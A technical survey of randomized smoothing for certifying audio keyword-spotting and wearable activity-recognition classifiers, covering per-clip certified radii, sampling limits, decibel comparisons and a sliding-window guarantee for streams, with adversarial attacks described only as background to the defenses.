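# Randomized smoothing for time-series and audio classifiers: certified human activity recognition and keyword spotting

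## How added noise gives a guarantee for a signal classifier

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. The classifier runs on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise added, and the method returns the most frequent answer. If that answer leads the others by enough, a theorem gives a size below which no change to the input can alter it. Researchers developed the method on photographs, but the theorem applies to any list of numbers, including a sound recording or the output of a motion sensor. These lists differ from photographs in length and scale, and both differences greatly affect how useful the guarantee is.

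### The two tasks and their data

Keyword spotting means detecting one spoken word out of a short fixed vocabulary. Phones and home speakers use it to catch phrases such as "Hey Siri". The models have to be small because they run on the device, since sending every sound in a house to a server would be costly and intrusive. The usual test data come from *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018), which has 105,829 recordings of 35 words, spoken by 2,618 people into phone and laptop microphones. Each recording lasts a second or less, and a full one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers, commonly scaled to between −1 and 1. Warden's standard test allows twelve answers, which are ten command words, "unknown word" and "silence". The example network scored 88.2% on it in 2018, and Warden expected better designs to beat that figure. An earlier version of the dataset has 64,727 recordings of 30 words, and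 *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes the differences. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, since the same network reached only 85.4% when Warden trained and tested it on the earlier one.

Human activity recognition means working out what a person is doing from sensors on the body. Smart watches use it to count steps and log workouts. Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* that the problem is far from solved and that accuracy on the harder benchmarks has stagnated, partly because labeled sensor data are scarce and even experts struggle to tell squats from walking by looking at the signal.

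The standard dataset is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), usually called UCI HAR, which is a relatively easy version of the task. Thirty volunteers wore a phone at the waist while walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope each took readings along three axes, 50 times a second. The dataset contains 10,299 windows from these recordings, each lasting 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings per axis. Across the six axes, a window is a list of 768 numbers, about a twentieth the length of a spoken clip.

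Neighboring UCI HAR windows overlap by half, so each reading normally appears in two of them. Windows also overlap on a real device, which slides a window along a continuous stream. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) note in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* that certificates for separate inputs do not carry over directly to streams. This section treats each clip or window as a separate input, and the next section gives a solution for streams.

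### What an attacker changes

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small distance of the original x but gets a different answer from the model. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes a genetic algorithm that produced such inputs from speech clips in the Speech Commands dataset. The algorithm added noise to each clip by changing only the 8 lowest bits of some of its 16-bit values. In each generation, it favored the candidates to which the model gave the highest score for a chosen wrong word, without using any information from inside the network. The attack succeeded on 87% of 4,500 pairings of a clip with a wrong word. Listeners labeled 1,500 of the successful clips, choosing the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's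 word 0.6% of the time. The experiment fed the files directly to the model, so it did not test sound played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

The evidence for motion sensors is similar but less precise. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, attacked a small network on UCI HAR, and one iterative attack made it misclassify 99.8% of windows. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that was not used to create the attack, misclassified 84.8% of the same altered windows. It already misclassified about 24% of unaltered test windows, so the attack did not cause all of its errors on the altered ones. The attack could also make large changes, moving each input value by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the inputs were 45 summary statistics of a window rather than its raw readings. The experiment shows that activity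 classifiers are vulnerable, but it does not measure how small a change would be enough to cause an error.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also repeat the finding from earlier work that adversarial changes cause far more errors than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. A classifier that works on a noisy street can therefore still fail when someone computes a faint change to fool it. Randomized smoothing addresses such computed changes. Its guarantee covers every change δ to the signal whose ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is below a stated radius, however the change is spread across the signal. With a radius of 0.5 on a 16,000-value clip, the guarantee covers a change of just under 0.5 in a single value or just under 0.004 in every value.

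Most everyday noise is too large for the guarantee to cover. A humming fan or a jolting bus changes every value in the window, and together these changes have an L2 norm well above the radii that smoothing can usually certify. A smoothed classifier may well handle such noise, but only ordinary testing can establish that.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, lands independently on each value of the input:

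g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Write p_A for the probability of the winning class A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, then g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p_A of a bell curve lies. A class that wins 84.1% of the noisy copies has a radius of 1σ, and one that wins 97.7% has a radius of 2σ. Earlier proofs for Gaussian smoothing guaranteed smaller radii.

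The proof considers the worst base classifier f consistent with what is known. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centered on x, and adding δ to the input shifts the cloud by δ without changing its shape. The only known fact about f is that it assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof then finds the smallest share of the shifted cloud that such a classifier could assign to A.

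The worst-case classifier f makes that share as small as possible by answering A where the second cloud is thin relative to the first. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's at a point z is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), which depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. The ratio shrinks as z moves in the opposite direction, so this classifier splits the space with a flat plane at right angles to δ and answers A everywhere on the side that δ points away from. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart.

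The region behind the plane holds a share p_A of the first cloud when the plane is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. Moving the cloud toward the plane by ‖δ‖ shortens that distance, and the share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Under that condition, A has a majority even for the worst classifier, so it also has one for the real classifier.

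Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula. They found that this reduces the radius only slightly, because the votes that do not go to the winner tend to go to a single other class.

No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because the plane-splitting classifier changes its answer beyond this one. For a particular network, though, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed answer never changes anywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. An input without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

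The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can include preprocessing. Most audio networks first turn the waveform into log-mel features, a table of sound energy by time and frequency band. If f includes this step, adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee about changes to the waveform. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) stress that the certificate applies to the space where the noise is added, so adding noise to the features gives a guarantee about changes to the features instead.

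A useful radius requires a base classifier that classifies noisy inputs correctly. In high dimensions, almost all noisy copies of an input lie far from the original. For a clip of 16,000 values, the distance is typically about 126σ. A network trained only on clean recordings has had no examples like these, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on inputs with Gaussian noise of the same σ.

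### Certifying one input

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm has four steps.

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the k votes for the candidate.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound L that lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α.
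4. If L is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate. If we used the same votes to choose the winner and measure its lead, any luck that helped a class win would also inflate its count.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. The chance of collecting k or more votes out of n rises with the true share p, and L is the value of p at which this chance reaches α. At any lower share, a count of k or more would have a probability below α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 as the standard settings. The failure probability α comes from the random draw of the noise. With these settings, the procedure returns a radius that is too large in at most one run in a thousand. In all other runs, any returned radius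 holds against every smaller change.

Suppose a clip of the word "stop" gets 9,200 votes out of 10,000, with α = 0.001. The raw share of 0.92 would give a radius of 1.41σ, but the procedure uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, about 0.911, and certifies a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.911)σ, or about 1.35σ. Ten times as many copies with the same share of votes would raise this only to 1.39σ. With 5,100 votes out of 10,000, the bound falls to roughly 0.495 and the classifier abstains, even though "stop" got the most votes. Certifying any radius takes about 5,155 votes.

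The theorem describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a working device can use only a limited number. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a routine that takes less computation and abstains when the two leading classes are too close to separate statistically. An attacker whose change is only slightly smaller than the certified radius may push the vote close to even. The ideal vote would still give the correct answer, but the device may often abstain.

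### The sampling ceiling

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives L = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that n copies can ever certify is

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies. For α = 0.001 the formula gives:

| Noisy copies (n) | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Sampling ceiling |
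|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies. Extra copies increase the certified radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous, and very little in a case like the 92% example. The main way to certify a much larger change is to raise σ, which makes the noisy copies harder to recognize.

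The ceiling is a quick check on published results. Park and colleagues report a median radius of 0.007996 at σ = 0.0025 on both of their audio datasets. That is 3.20σ, the ceiling for 10,000 copies, so at least half of the radii had reached the ceiling. The median therefore mostly reflects the noise level and the number of copies, and doesn't show how much larger a change those clips could withstand.

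Voráček shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly looser than necessary and proposes a randomized version with the same failure probability. The new bound certifies larger radii, most noticeably near the maximum that the number of copies allows, but the gain is small. For a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, the typical radius rises from 3.20σ to about 3.23σ.

In the attack on spoken commands, altering the 8 lowest bits of a value can shift it by at most 0.0078 on the scale from −1 to 1. Shifting all 16,000 values that far would produce a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.98. Certifying against every change of that size with 10,000 copies would need a noise level of at least 0.31, close to a third of the largest possible amplitude, even with a unanimous vote. Alzantot and colleagues altered only some of the values, so their changes were smaller, but very quiet noise cannot certify against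 every change such an attack allows.

### Radii in decibels

A radius of 0.008 means little without the size of the signal. Audio engineers compare sizes in decibels, and the same scale puts radii from different studies side by side. The certified SNR is the ratio of the signal's norm to the certified radius:

certified SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/R).

A lower figure is a stronger guarantee, since it means that the classifier withstands changes closer in size to the signal itself. Studies often state the loudness of the smoothing noise in the same way. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d values has a norm close to σ√d, so

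noise SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/(σ√d)).

Subtracting the second from the first removes the signal's norm:

certified SNR = noise SNR + 10·log₁₀(d) − 20·log₁₀(R/σ).

The middle term arises because noise is added to all d values, so the total size of the noise grows with √d while the radius stays at a few σ. For a one-second clip at 16 kHz, the term is 42.0 dB. The last term offsets at most 10.1 dB of this with 10,000 copies, or 11.6 dB with 100,000. With 10,000 copies, any change certified for such a clip is therefore at least 31.9 dB below the noise. Even with noise as loud as the speech (0 dB), the guarantee could cover only changes up to 2.5% of the speech's size. For a UCI HAR window of 768 values, the minimum gap is 18.8 dB and the corresponding limit is 11.5%.

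Long signals are at less of a disadvantage than this suggests because they carry redundant information. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image classifier that first averages each two-by-two block of pixels can tolerate twice the noise and certify twice the radius. Similarly, when the sampling rate of a sound doubles, a network that averages neighboring pairs of samples can tolerate √2 times the noise and certify √2 times the radius. The norm of a smoothly varying signal grows by about the same factor, so the certified SNR hardly changes. Certified SNR in decibels is therefore a fairer basis than raw radius for comparing recordings at different sampling rates.

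Decibel figures can also mislead. Park and colleagues' radius of 0.007996 corresponds to 83.98 dB on one dataset and 90.97 dB on the other, because the waveforms differ in energy. The conversion gives 83.98 dB for a 16,000-value clip with a root-mean-square level of 1 (a noise SNR of 52.04 dB, plus 42.04, minus 10.10). That suggests the clips were scaled to a standard level before the noise was added, in which case the radius does not refer to the original recording's amplitude. For accelerometer data, UCI HAR supplies both total acceleration, which includes gravity, and an estimate of the body's own acceleration. Gravity adds a large constant to the signal's norm, so the same radius looks weaker in decibels on total acceleration, though the protection is identical.

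### Three kinds of accuracy

The accuracy lost in exchange for a guarantee is visible only when three figures are reported separately. Undefended accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right without smoothing, such as Warden's 88.2%. Clean accuracy is the share of the same inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right. It is usually lower because the base classifier has to label noisy inputs, and the difference is the accuracy a user loses when there is no attack. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions and correct answers with a smaller radius both count against it.

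Cohen and colleagues note that certified accuracy at r = 0 is clean accuracy. It can only fall as r grows, as their results show on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, so the largest radius they could certify was 3.81σ.

| Noise level σ | Sampling ceiling | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
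|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The sampling ceiling causes the zeros for the two lowest noise levels. With σ = 0.12, no photograph can have a certified radius of 0.5, however good the network is. No noise level is best at every radius. The lowest gives the best clean accuracy, but only the highest certifies more than a tenth of the photographs at a radius of 1.5. A certified accuracy therefore means little without its radius and noise level. Some of the sensor studies summarize the whole curve as the average certified radius, which counts every error as a radius of zero.

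## A guarantee for a continuous stream of keywords or activities

A phone that listens for a keyword or logs a workout receives one long signal and repeatedly classifies its most recent stretch, called the window. Kania et al. (2025), in *Inference-Driven Window Sizing for Enhanced Human Activity Recognition in IoT Devices*, call the sliding window the most widely used way to divide activity signals. Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for classifiers that work this way and tested it on spoken keywords and human activities. The guarantee limits how far an attacker can lower the average accuracy over a stream, and the classifier needs only one noisy copy of its input for each prediction.

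### Why a certificate for each window is not enough

Kumar and colleagues divide the stream into items x₁, x₂, …, x_t, each a short block of readings. The window holds the latest w items. With w = 2, each prediction uses the newest item and the one before it. Every item therefore appears in two windows, so changing it can cause two errors.

The theorem from the previous section still holds for each window on its own, whatever the attacker does to the rest of the stream. But an attacker on a stream can choose how much to change the input at each moment. Certified accuracy at 0.5 covers an attacker who changes every input by less than 0.5. An attacker who leaves nine items alone and changes the tenth by 5 makes an average change of 0.5 per item, but the change to the tenth is ten times the certified radius. Kumar and colleagues mention that an attacker might wait until a trading program is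 about to recommend a purchase or a self-driving car is approaching a stop sign.

Two of the three researchers had already worked on attackers who adapt over time. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) studies programs that choose a series of actions and collect rewards. The method adds noise to what the program observes at each step and certifies the total reward (Kumar, *Research Statement*). If each decision can depend on everything that came before, guarantees of this type weaken as the series gets longer and become meaningless for very long streams. A sliding window avoids this because an item can affect at most w predictions, however long the stream runs.

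### The attacker's budget

The attacker sits between the sensor and the classifier, knows every parameter of the network, and can alter items before the network receives them. The only limit is on the average size of the changes. In the simpler version of the problem, the attacker alters each item once, turning x_i into x_i′, and the budget ε limits the average ℓ2 change per item:

(1/t) Σᵢ ‖x_i − x_i′‖ ≤ ε.

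A sound played into the room works roughly like this, because the microphone records it once and the same altered samples appear in every window that includes them.

In the stronger version, the attacker can alter an item afresh each time a window includes it. An item then has w altered forms, x_i¹ to x_iʷ, and the budget averages over all of them:

(1/(wt)) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖x_i − x_iᵏ‖ ≤ ε.

This attacker would need control of the software that passes each window to the network. If all w forms of an item are identical, the second budget reduces to the first, so a guarantee for the stronger version covers both.

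Neither version requires the attacker to stay within ε at every moment. It can perturb early items less so that it can perturb later ones more, or exceed ε early and compensate by leaving later items unchanged.

The defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the window, runs the network once and returns its answer. Unlike the smoothed classifier defined earlier, it takes no vote, so "one-copy classifier" is a clearer name for it. Let f̃_i be the probability, over the noise, that its answer at step i is correct. The guarantee concerns the average of f̃_i over the stream, which is the expected accuracy. The proof also works for other performance measures that score each prediction between 0 and 1.

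### From one altered item to a whole stream

The proof starts from the total variation between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a score between 0 and 1 depends on a random input, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most their total variation. The difference reaches this bound when the score is 1 wherever the first distribution is denser and 0 everywhere else.

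**One item.** As in the earlier proof, altering an item by δ shifts the cloud of its noisy copies. Because the cloud is round, only the length of the shift matters and not its direction, so the problem reduces to two bell curves whose centers are ‖δ‖ apart. They cross halfway between the centers. The total variation is therefore the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation σ lands within ‖δ‖/2 of its mean:

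ψ(‖δ‖) = 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1 = erf(‖δ‖/(2√2σ)).

Here erf is the Gauss error function, a rescaled form of Φ. The function ψ starts at 0 and rises toward 1, more and more slowly.

Suppose a single window has w = 2 items and the attacker changes it from (a, b) to (a′, b′). We can bound the effect on the probability of a correct answer by replacing one item at a time. Going from (a, b) to (a, b′) changes the probability by at most ψ(‖b − b′‖), and going from (a, b′) to (a′, b′) changes it by at most ψ(‖a − a′‖). The probability therefore falls by at most the sum of these two bounds. For longer windows, the sum has w terms.

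The average loss over the whole stream is the sum of these losses over all the windows, divided by t. Each item appears in at most w windows, so this average is at most w times the average of ψ(‖x_i − x_i′‖).

**Uneven spending.** The last step replaces the individual changes by their average. Because ψ flattens as it rises, Jensen's inequality applies, and the average of ψ over a set of changes is at most ψ of their average. With σ = 1, for example, two changes of size 1 give an average ψ of 0.383, while one change of size 2 and one of size 0 give only 0.341. The average change is at most ε, which gives the theorem:

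loss of average accuracy ≤ wψ(ε).

The formula does not depend on the length of the stream. Kumar and colleagues obtain the same formula for the stronger attacker by replacing the items with each window's own altered versions and averaging over all wt changes. The argument also works for other types of noise, with a different ψ. If the noise is drawn uniformly from an interval of width b around each value, and changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, ψ is that sum divided by b.

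### What the bound allows an attacker to do

With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the average change is a quarter of σ, so ψ(0.1) = 2Φ(0.125) − 1 = 0.0995. The bound on the loss is twice that, or 19.9 percentage points. If the one-copy classifier labels 85% of an unaltered stream correctly, no attacker with this budget can reduce its expected accuracy below about 65%.

The bound grows quickly with ε. With w = 2, it reaches 100 points at ε = 1.35σ, where ψ(ε) = 0.5, and excludes nothing beyond that. The guarantee becomes empty sooner for a real classifier, because its accuracy starts below 100%. If the accuracy starts at 90%, the guarantee is empty from about ε = 1.2σ.

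Part of this comes from adding up the losses item by item. For Gaussian noise, a tighter bound follows from treating the window as one long list of numbers. The noise on the whole window is a single round cloud, and altering the window moves its center by the ℓ2 norm of the combined change. The loss for that window is then at most ψ of this norm. The norm of the combined change is never larger than the sum of the changes to the separate items, and those sums average at most wε over the stream. Jensen's inequality then gives

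loss of average accuracy ≤ ψ(wε).

This bound never exceeds wψ(ε), again because ψ flattens as it rises. It also stays below 100 percentage points for any finite budget. The table gives both bounds in percentage points.

| Average change ε | wψ(ε), w = 2 | ψ(wε), w = 2 | wψ(ε), w = 4 | ψ(wε), w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| 0.25σ | 19.9 | 19.7 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| 0.5σ | 39.5 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 68.3 |
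| σ | 76.6 | 68.3 | empty | 95.4 |
| 1.35σ | empty | 82.3 | empty | 99.3 |

For small budgets the two bounds are almost equal, so the improvement matters mostly where the guarantee is already weak. Kumar and colleagues say they have not proved their bound tight and that later work could improve it. The joint-window version cannot be improved unless more is known about the classifier, such as its clean accuracy. An attacker can alter only every w-th item, each by wε, so that every window contains exactly one change. A network whose decision boundary lies halfway between the original and altered items, perpendicular to the change, would lose exactly ψ(wε).

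The tighter bound requires that the attacker's changes not depend on the noise still in the window. Drawing fresh noise for every prediction ensures this. If a device instead adds noise to each item once and reuses it, an attacker who learns that noise from an earlier prediction could use it to choose the next change, and the simple argument above would no longer apply.

### The two experiments

For keywords, Kumar and colleagues used recordings of the digits "zero" to "nine" from Speech Commands. They mixed in the dataset's background recordings, such as a running tap and an exercise bike, and joined the words into longer clips with noise of varying length between them. Noise was an eleventh class. Each item is a quarter of a second of sound, stored as 4,000 values between 0 and 1, so a window of two items covers half a second. The correct label for a window is the class that takes up most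 of it. A window often contains only part of a word, so accuracies are not comparable with those on Warden's test of complete clips.

For activities, they used the continuous UCI HAR recordings instead of the ready-made 2.56-second windows. Each item contains five seconds of movement, with 250 readings on each of six axes, so a window of two items covers ten seconds. They standardized the signals to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

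Both tasks use M5, an existing convolutional network for raw audio waveforms, with 128 channels for keywords and 32 for activities. The researchers trained a separate network for each noise level, for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. The next table gives wψ(ε) for their noise levels, with w = 2.

| Task | Noise level σ | Average change per item that can cost 20 points | Average change at which the bound is empty |
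|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Keywords | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Keywords | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Keywords | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Keywords | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Activities | 4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Activities | 6 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Activities | 8 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Activities | 10 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

The keyword budgets are small. At σ = 0.4, the bound already allows a loss of 20 points for an average change of 0.1 per item, while the noise on an item has a norm of about 25, some 250 times larger. The attack described in the previous section, which changes the 8 lowest bits of each value, can move a value by at most 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving all 4,000 values of an item that far is a change of about 0.25. If an attacker did this to every item, the bound would allow a loss of about 24 points at σ = 0.8 and 48 points at σ = 0.4, and it would guarantee nothing at σ = 0.1.

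The noise added to the activity data is much larger than the signal. After standardization, a typical reading is about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 to 10. A network can still learn something because each window has 500 readings per axis, and averaging them reduces the noise to about 0.45 at σ = 10. Lying down turns the phone relative to gravity and shifts these averages, so posture is probably easier to recognize through the noise than the finer differences between walking on level ground and walking upstairs. A typical item has a norm of about 39, so the change that can cause a 20-point drop is about 2.6% of the signal's size at σ = 4 and 6.5% at σ = 10, or 32 and 24 decibels below the signal.

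These figures cover only the accuracy lost to an attack. The guaranteed accuracy also depends on how accurate the network is under noise alone, and Kumar and colleagues present accuracies only as plotted curves. More noise makes the guaranteed accuracy fall more slowly as ε grows, but it usually lowers the accuracy at ε = 0.

With the best noise level chosen at each budget, smaller windows give stronger guarantees on both tasks. The formula makes this likely, since the loss it allows grows with w, and in the experiment the extra context in a longer window did not make up for the weaker bound. If the attacker concentrates its change in one item per window, however, reducing w improves the guarantee only if the window also covers less time. Dividing the same stretch of signal into items twice as long halves w but doubles the average change per item, so ψ(wε) stays the same.

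### Attacks that save their budget

To see how close real attacks come to the bound, Kumar and colleagues built one that saves its budget. When a new item arrives, the attack calculates its remaining budget by subtracting what it has used from the total allowed so far. It first checks whether the network misclassifies the unchanged item, then tries 15 evenly spaced change sizes up to the remaining budget. For each size, it uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the item in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct answer, while keeping the change within that size. The attack applies the smallest change that causes an error. If none does, it leaves the item unchanged and keeps the budget for later.

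This attack can alter each item only once and has already altered the older items in the window, so it can change only the newest one. In the stronger version of the problem, the attack can alter the whole window at every step.

They ran the attacks on undefended networks and on networks trained with noise. For the networks trained with noise, they tested the once-only attack on both tasks and the stronger attack on activities. Accuracy stayed above the guarantee in every case. The theorem already implies this, so the result mainly confirms that the certificates were computed correctly. On activities, altering every window separately did much more damage than altering each item once, and brought the accuracy closer to the guaranteed minimum. The bound uses the same formula for both attackers, so it is probably more pessimistic about the weaker one. The remaining gap between measured and guaranteed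 accuracy could also come from the attacks, which use the smallest change that causes an error at the current step, without accounting for later steps.

### One noisy copy per prediction

Voráček calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. A keyword spotter that makes a new prediction for every quarter-second item runs its network four times a second. A vote over 10,000 noisy copies would raise that to 40,000 runs a second, while the one-copy classifier needs only four. The one-copy classifier adds no computation except generating the noise, and it never abstains.

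The drawback of predicting from a single noisy copy is that the answers are random. If the network recognizes "seven" in 80% of the noisy copies of some window, a majority vote over many copies is almost always right about that window, but a single copy is wrong one time in five, so the same recording can get different answers on two runs. This randomness affects each individual prediction but averages out over a long stream. With fresh noise for each prediction, the accuracy over 10,000 predictions typically falls within about half a percentage point of its expected value.

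The guarantee does not protect single predictions either. Suppose the budget is ε = 0.25σ per item and the attacker does nothing for 20 items, which takes five seconds in the keyword experiment and a little under two minutes in the activity experiment. The unused budget then allows a change of 5σ, which can lower the probability of a correct answer by up to 99 percentage points in each window that contains it.

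A guarantee on average accuracy is least useful when the important moments are rare. In an ordinary home, very few of a keyword spotter's windows contain the keyword. If 2% do, an attacker could make the device miss every one and lower the average accuracy by only 2 points. A guarantee that accuracy falls by at most 20 points does not rule this out. Such a guarantee is more useful for quantities that add up over time, such as the hours a person spends sitting or walking each day, because a few wrong windows make little difference to the total.

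The theorem limits how much an attack can lower the accuracy on a stream, compared with the same stream unaltered. To guarantee a minimum accuracy, a user also has to know the accuracy without an attack. A labeled test stream gives an estimate of this, but if a new user walks differently from the volunteers in the dataset, the accuracy without an attack may be lower, and so will the guaranteed minimum.

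### Comparison with the theorem for separate clips

With w = 1, each item is a separate input and the streaming bound becomes ψ(ε). For this case, the proof by Cohen and colleagues in the previous section limits the loss to

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where p is the share of a clip's noisy copies that the network gets right without an attack. This bound is at least as tight, because it uses p. Kumar and colleagues describe the gap as small for changes up to 2σ, but it depends heavily on p. The table gives the largest possible loss in percentage points.

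| Change ε | Streaming bound ψ(ε) | Per-clip bound, p = 0.70 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5σ | 19.7 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| σ | 38.3 | 38.3 | 28.9 | 8.2 |
| 2σ | 68.3 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 36.2 |

The two bounds are nearly equal for a network that classifies 70% of noisy copies correctly, but for one that classifies 99% correctly, the streaming bound allows several times as much loss as the other bound at every change up to σ.

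The per-clip figures, however, assume that every clip receives a change of the same size, and an attacker who can save its budget for certain clips can do more damage. Suppose p = 0.99 for every item and the average change is 0.5σ. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the loss is at most 2.4 points. If it instead changes every sixth item by 3σ, the average change is the same, but each changed item can lose 74 points, for an average loss of 12.3 points over the stream. Concentrating the budget does more damage because, when p is high, the loss grows slowly at first and then steeply. The function ψ has no such slow start, so its limit is looser for small changes but holds however the attacker divides the budget.

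Certificates for separate windows can still produce a guarantee for a stream, if we count how many answers an attacker could change. Suppose every window had a certified radius R under a majority vote. The attacker would have to change a window by at least R to alter its answer. The changes to all t windows add up to at most wtε, so the attacker could alter at most a share wε/R of the answers. With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, that share is 15.6% if every window has a radius of 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 sampled copies can certify, and 25% if every radius is 2σ. The one-copy classifier's limit of 19.9 points lies between these, and that classifier needs one ten-thousandth of the computing. The majority vote may still guarantee a higher accuracy, since its clean accuracy is usually higher.

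### Later work

The streaming guarantee is part of a wider effort to certify models against attackers who vary their budget between inputs. *Research Statement* describes a related method for distribution shifts, which are changes across a whole dataset, such as a different color balance in a set of photographs. That method also limits the average change and lets the size of the change vary between inputs, but it assumes that changing one input does not affect the prediction for another. Kumar's dissertation, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, presents both methods and the one for reinforcement learning.

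No later study seems to have applied the streaming bound to another task or tightened it. Sadasivan (2025), in *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI*, includes the work in a chapter on the robustness of classifiers and still lists it as a 2023 preprint. *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* studies the related problem of adaptive attackers who corrupt a model's training, instead of its inputs, while it learns from a stream of new data. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) uses majority votes and certifies a radius for each time series separately, as do most other studies of sound and sensor signals.

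## Keyword clips smoothed with quiet noise

When a study certifies each clip separately, the radius depends heavily on what the software does to a recording before and after adding the noise. Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this in June 2026 on Speech Commands, with the standard twelve classes, and ESC-50, which has five-second environmental sounds, such as barking dogs and rain, in 50 classes. They propose no new theorem, but they argue that two audio certificates can have the same radius and still guarantee different things. Their noise was quiet enough that it barely reduced keyword accuracy, but the changes they certified are tiny. At the lower noise levels, these changes are smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary 16-bit sound file.

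### Three places for the noise

Before a recording reaches an audio classifier, software usually resamples it, sets its volume, cuts or pads it to a fixed length and computes log-mel features. Randomized smoothing can add noise to the waveform or to the features. If it adds noise to the waveform, a later preprocessing step can alter the noisy waveform before it reaches the network.

For waveform noise, Park and colleagues scale each clip to a standard volume, then add the noise and pass the result to a network that computes log-mel features as its first step. The radius is a distance between waveforms at that volume.

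The gain is computed once, from the clean clip. A real attacker might alter the recording before this step, and the software would then compute a slightly different gain. This hardly matters for small changes. If the change is a fraction ρ of the recording's norm, then once both versions are set to the same volume, they differ by at most ρ/(1 − ρ/2) of their shared norm. For a change 66 dB below the speech, this bound exceeds ρ by about one part in 4,000. The certified SNR therefore applies to the original recording almost unchanged, but the raw radius has to be divided by the gain.

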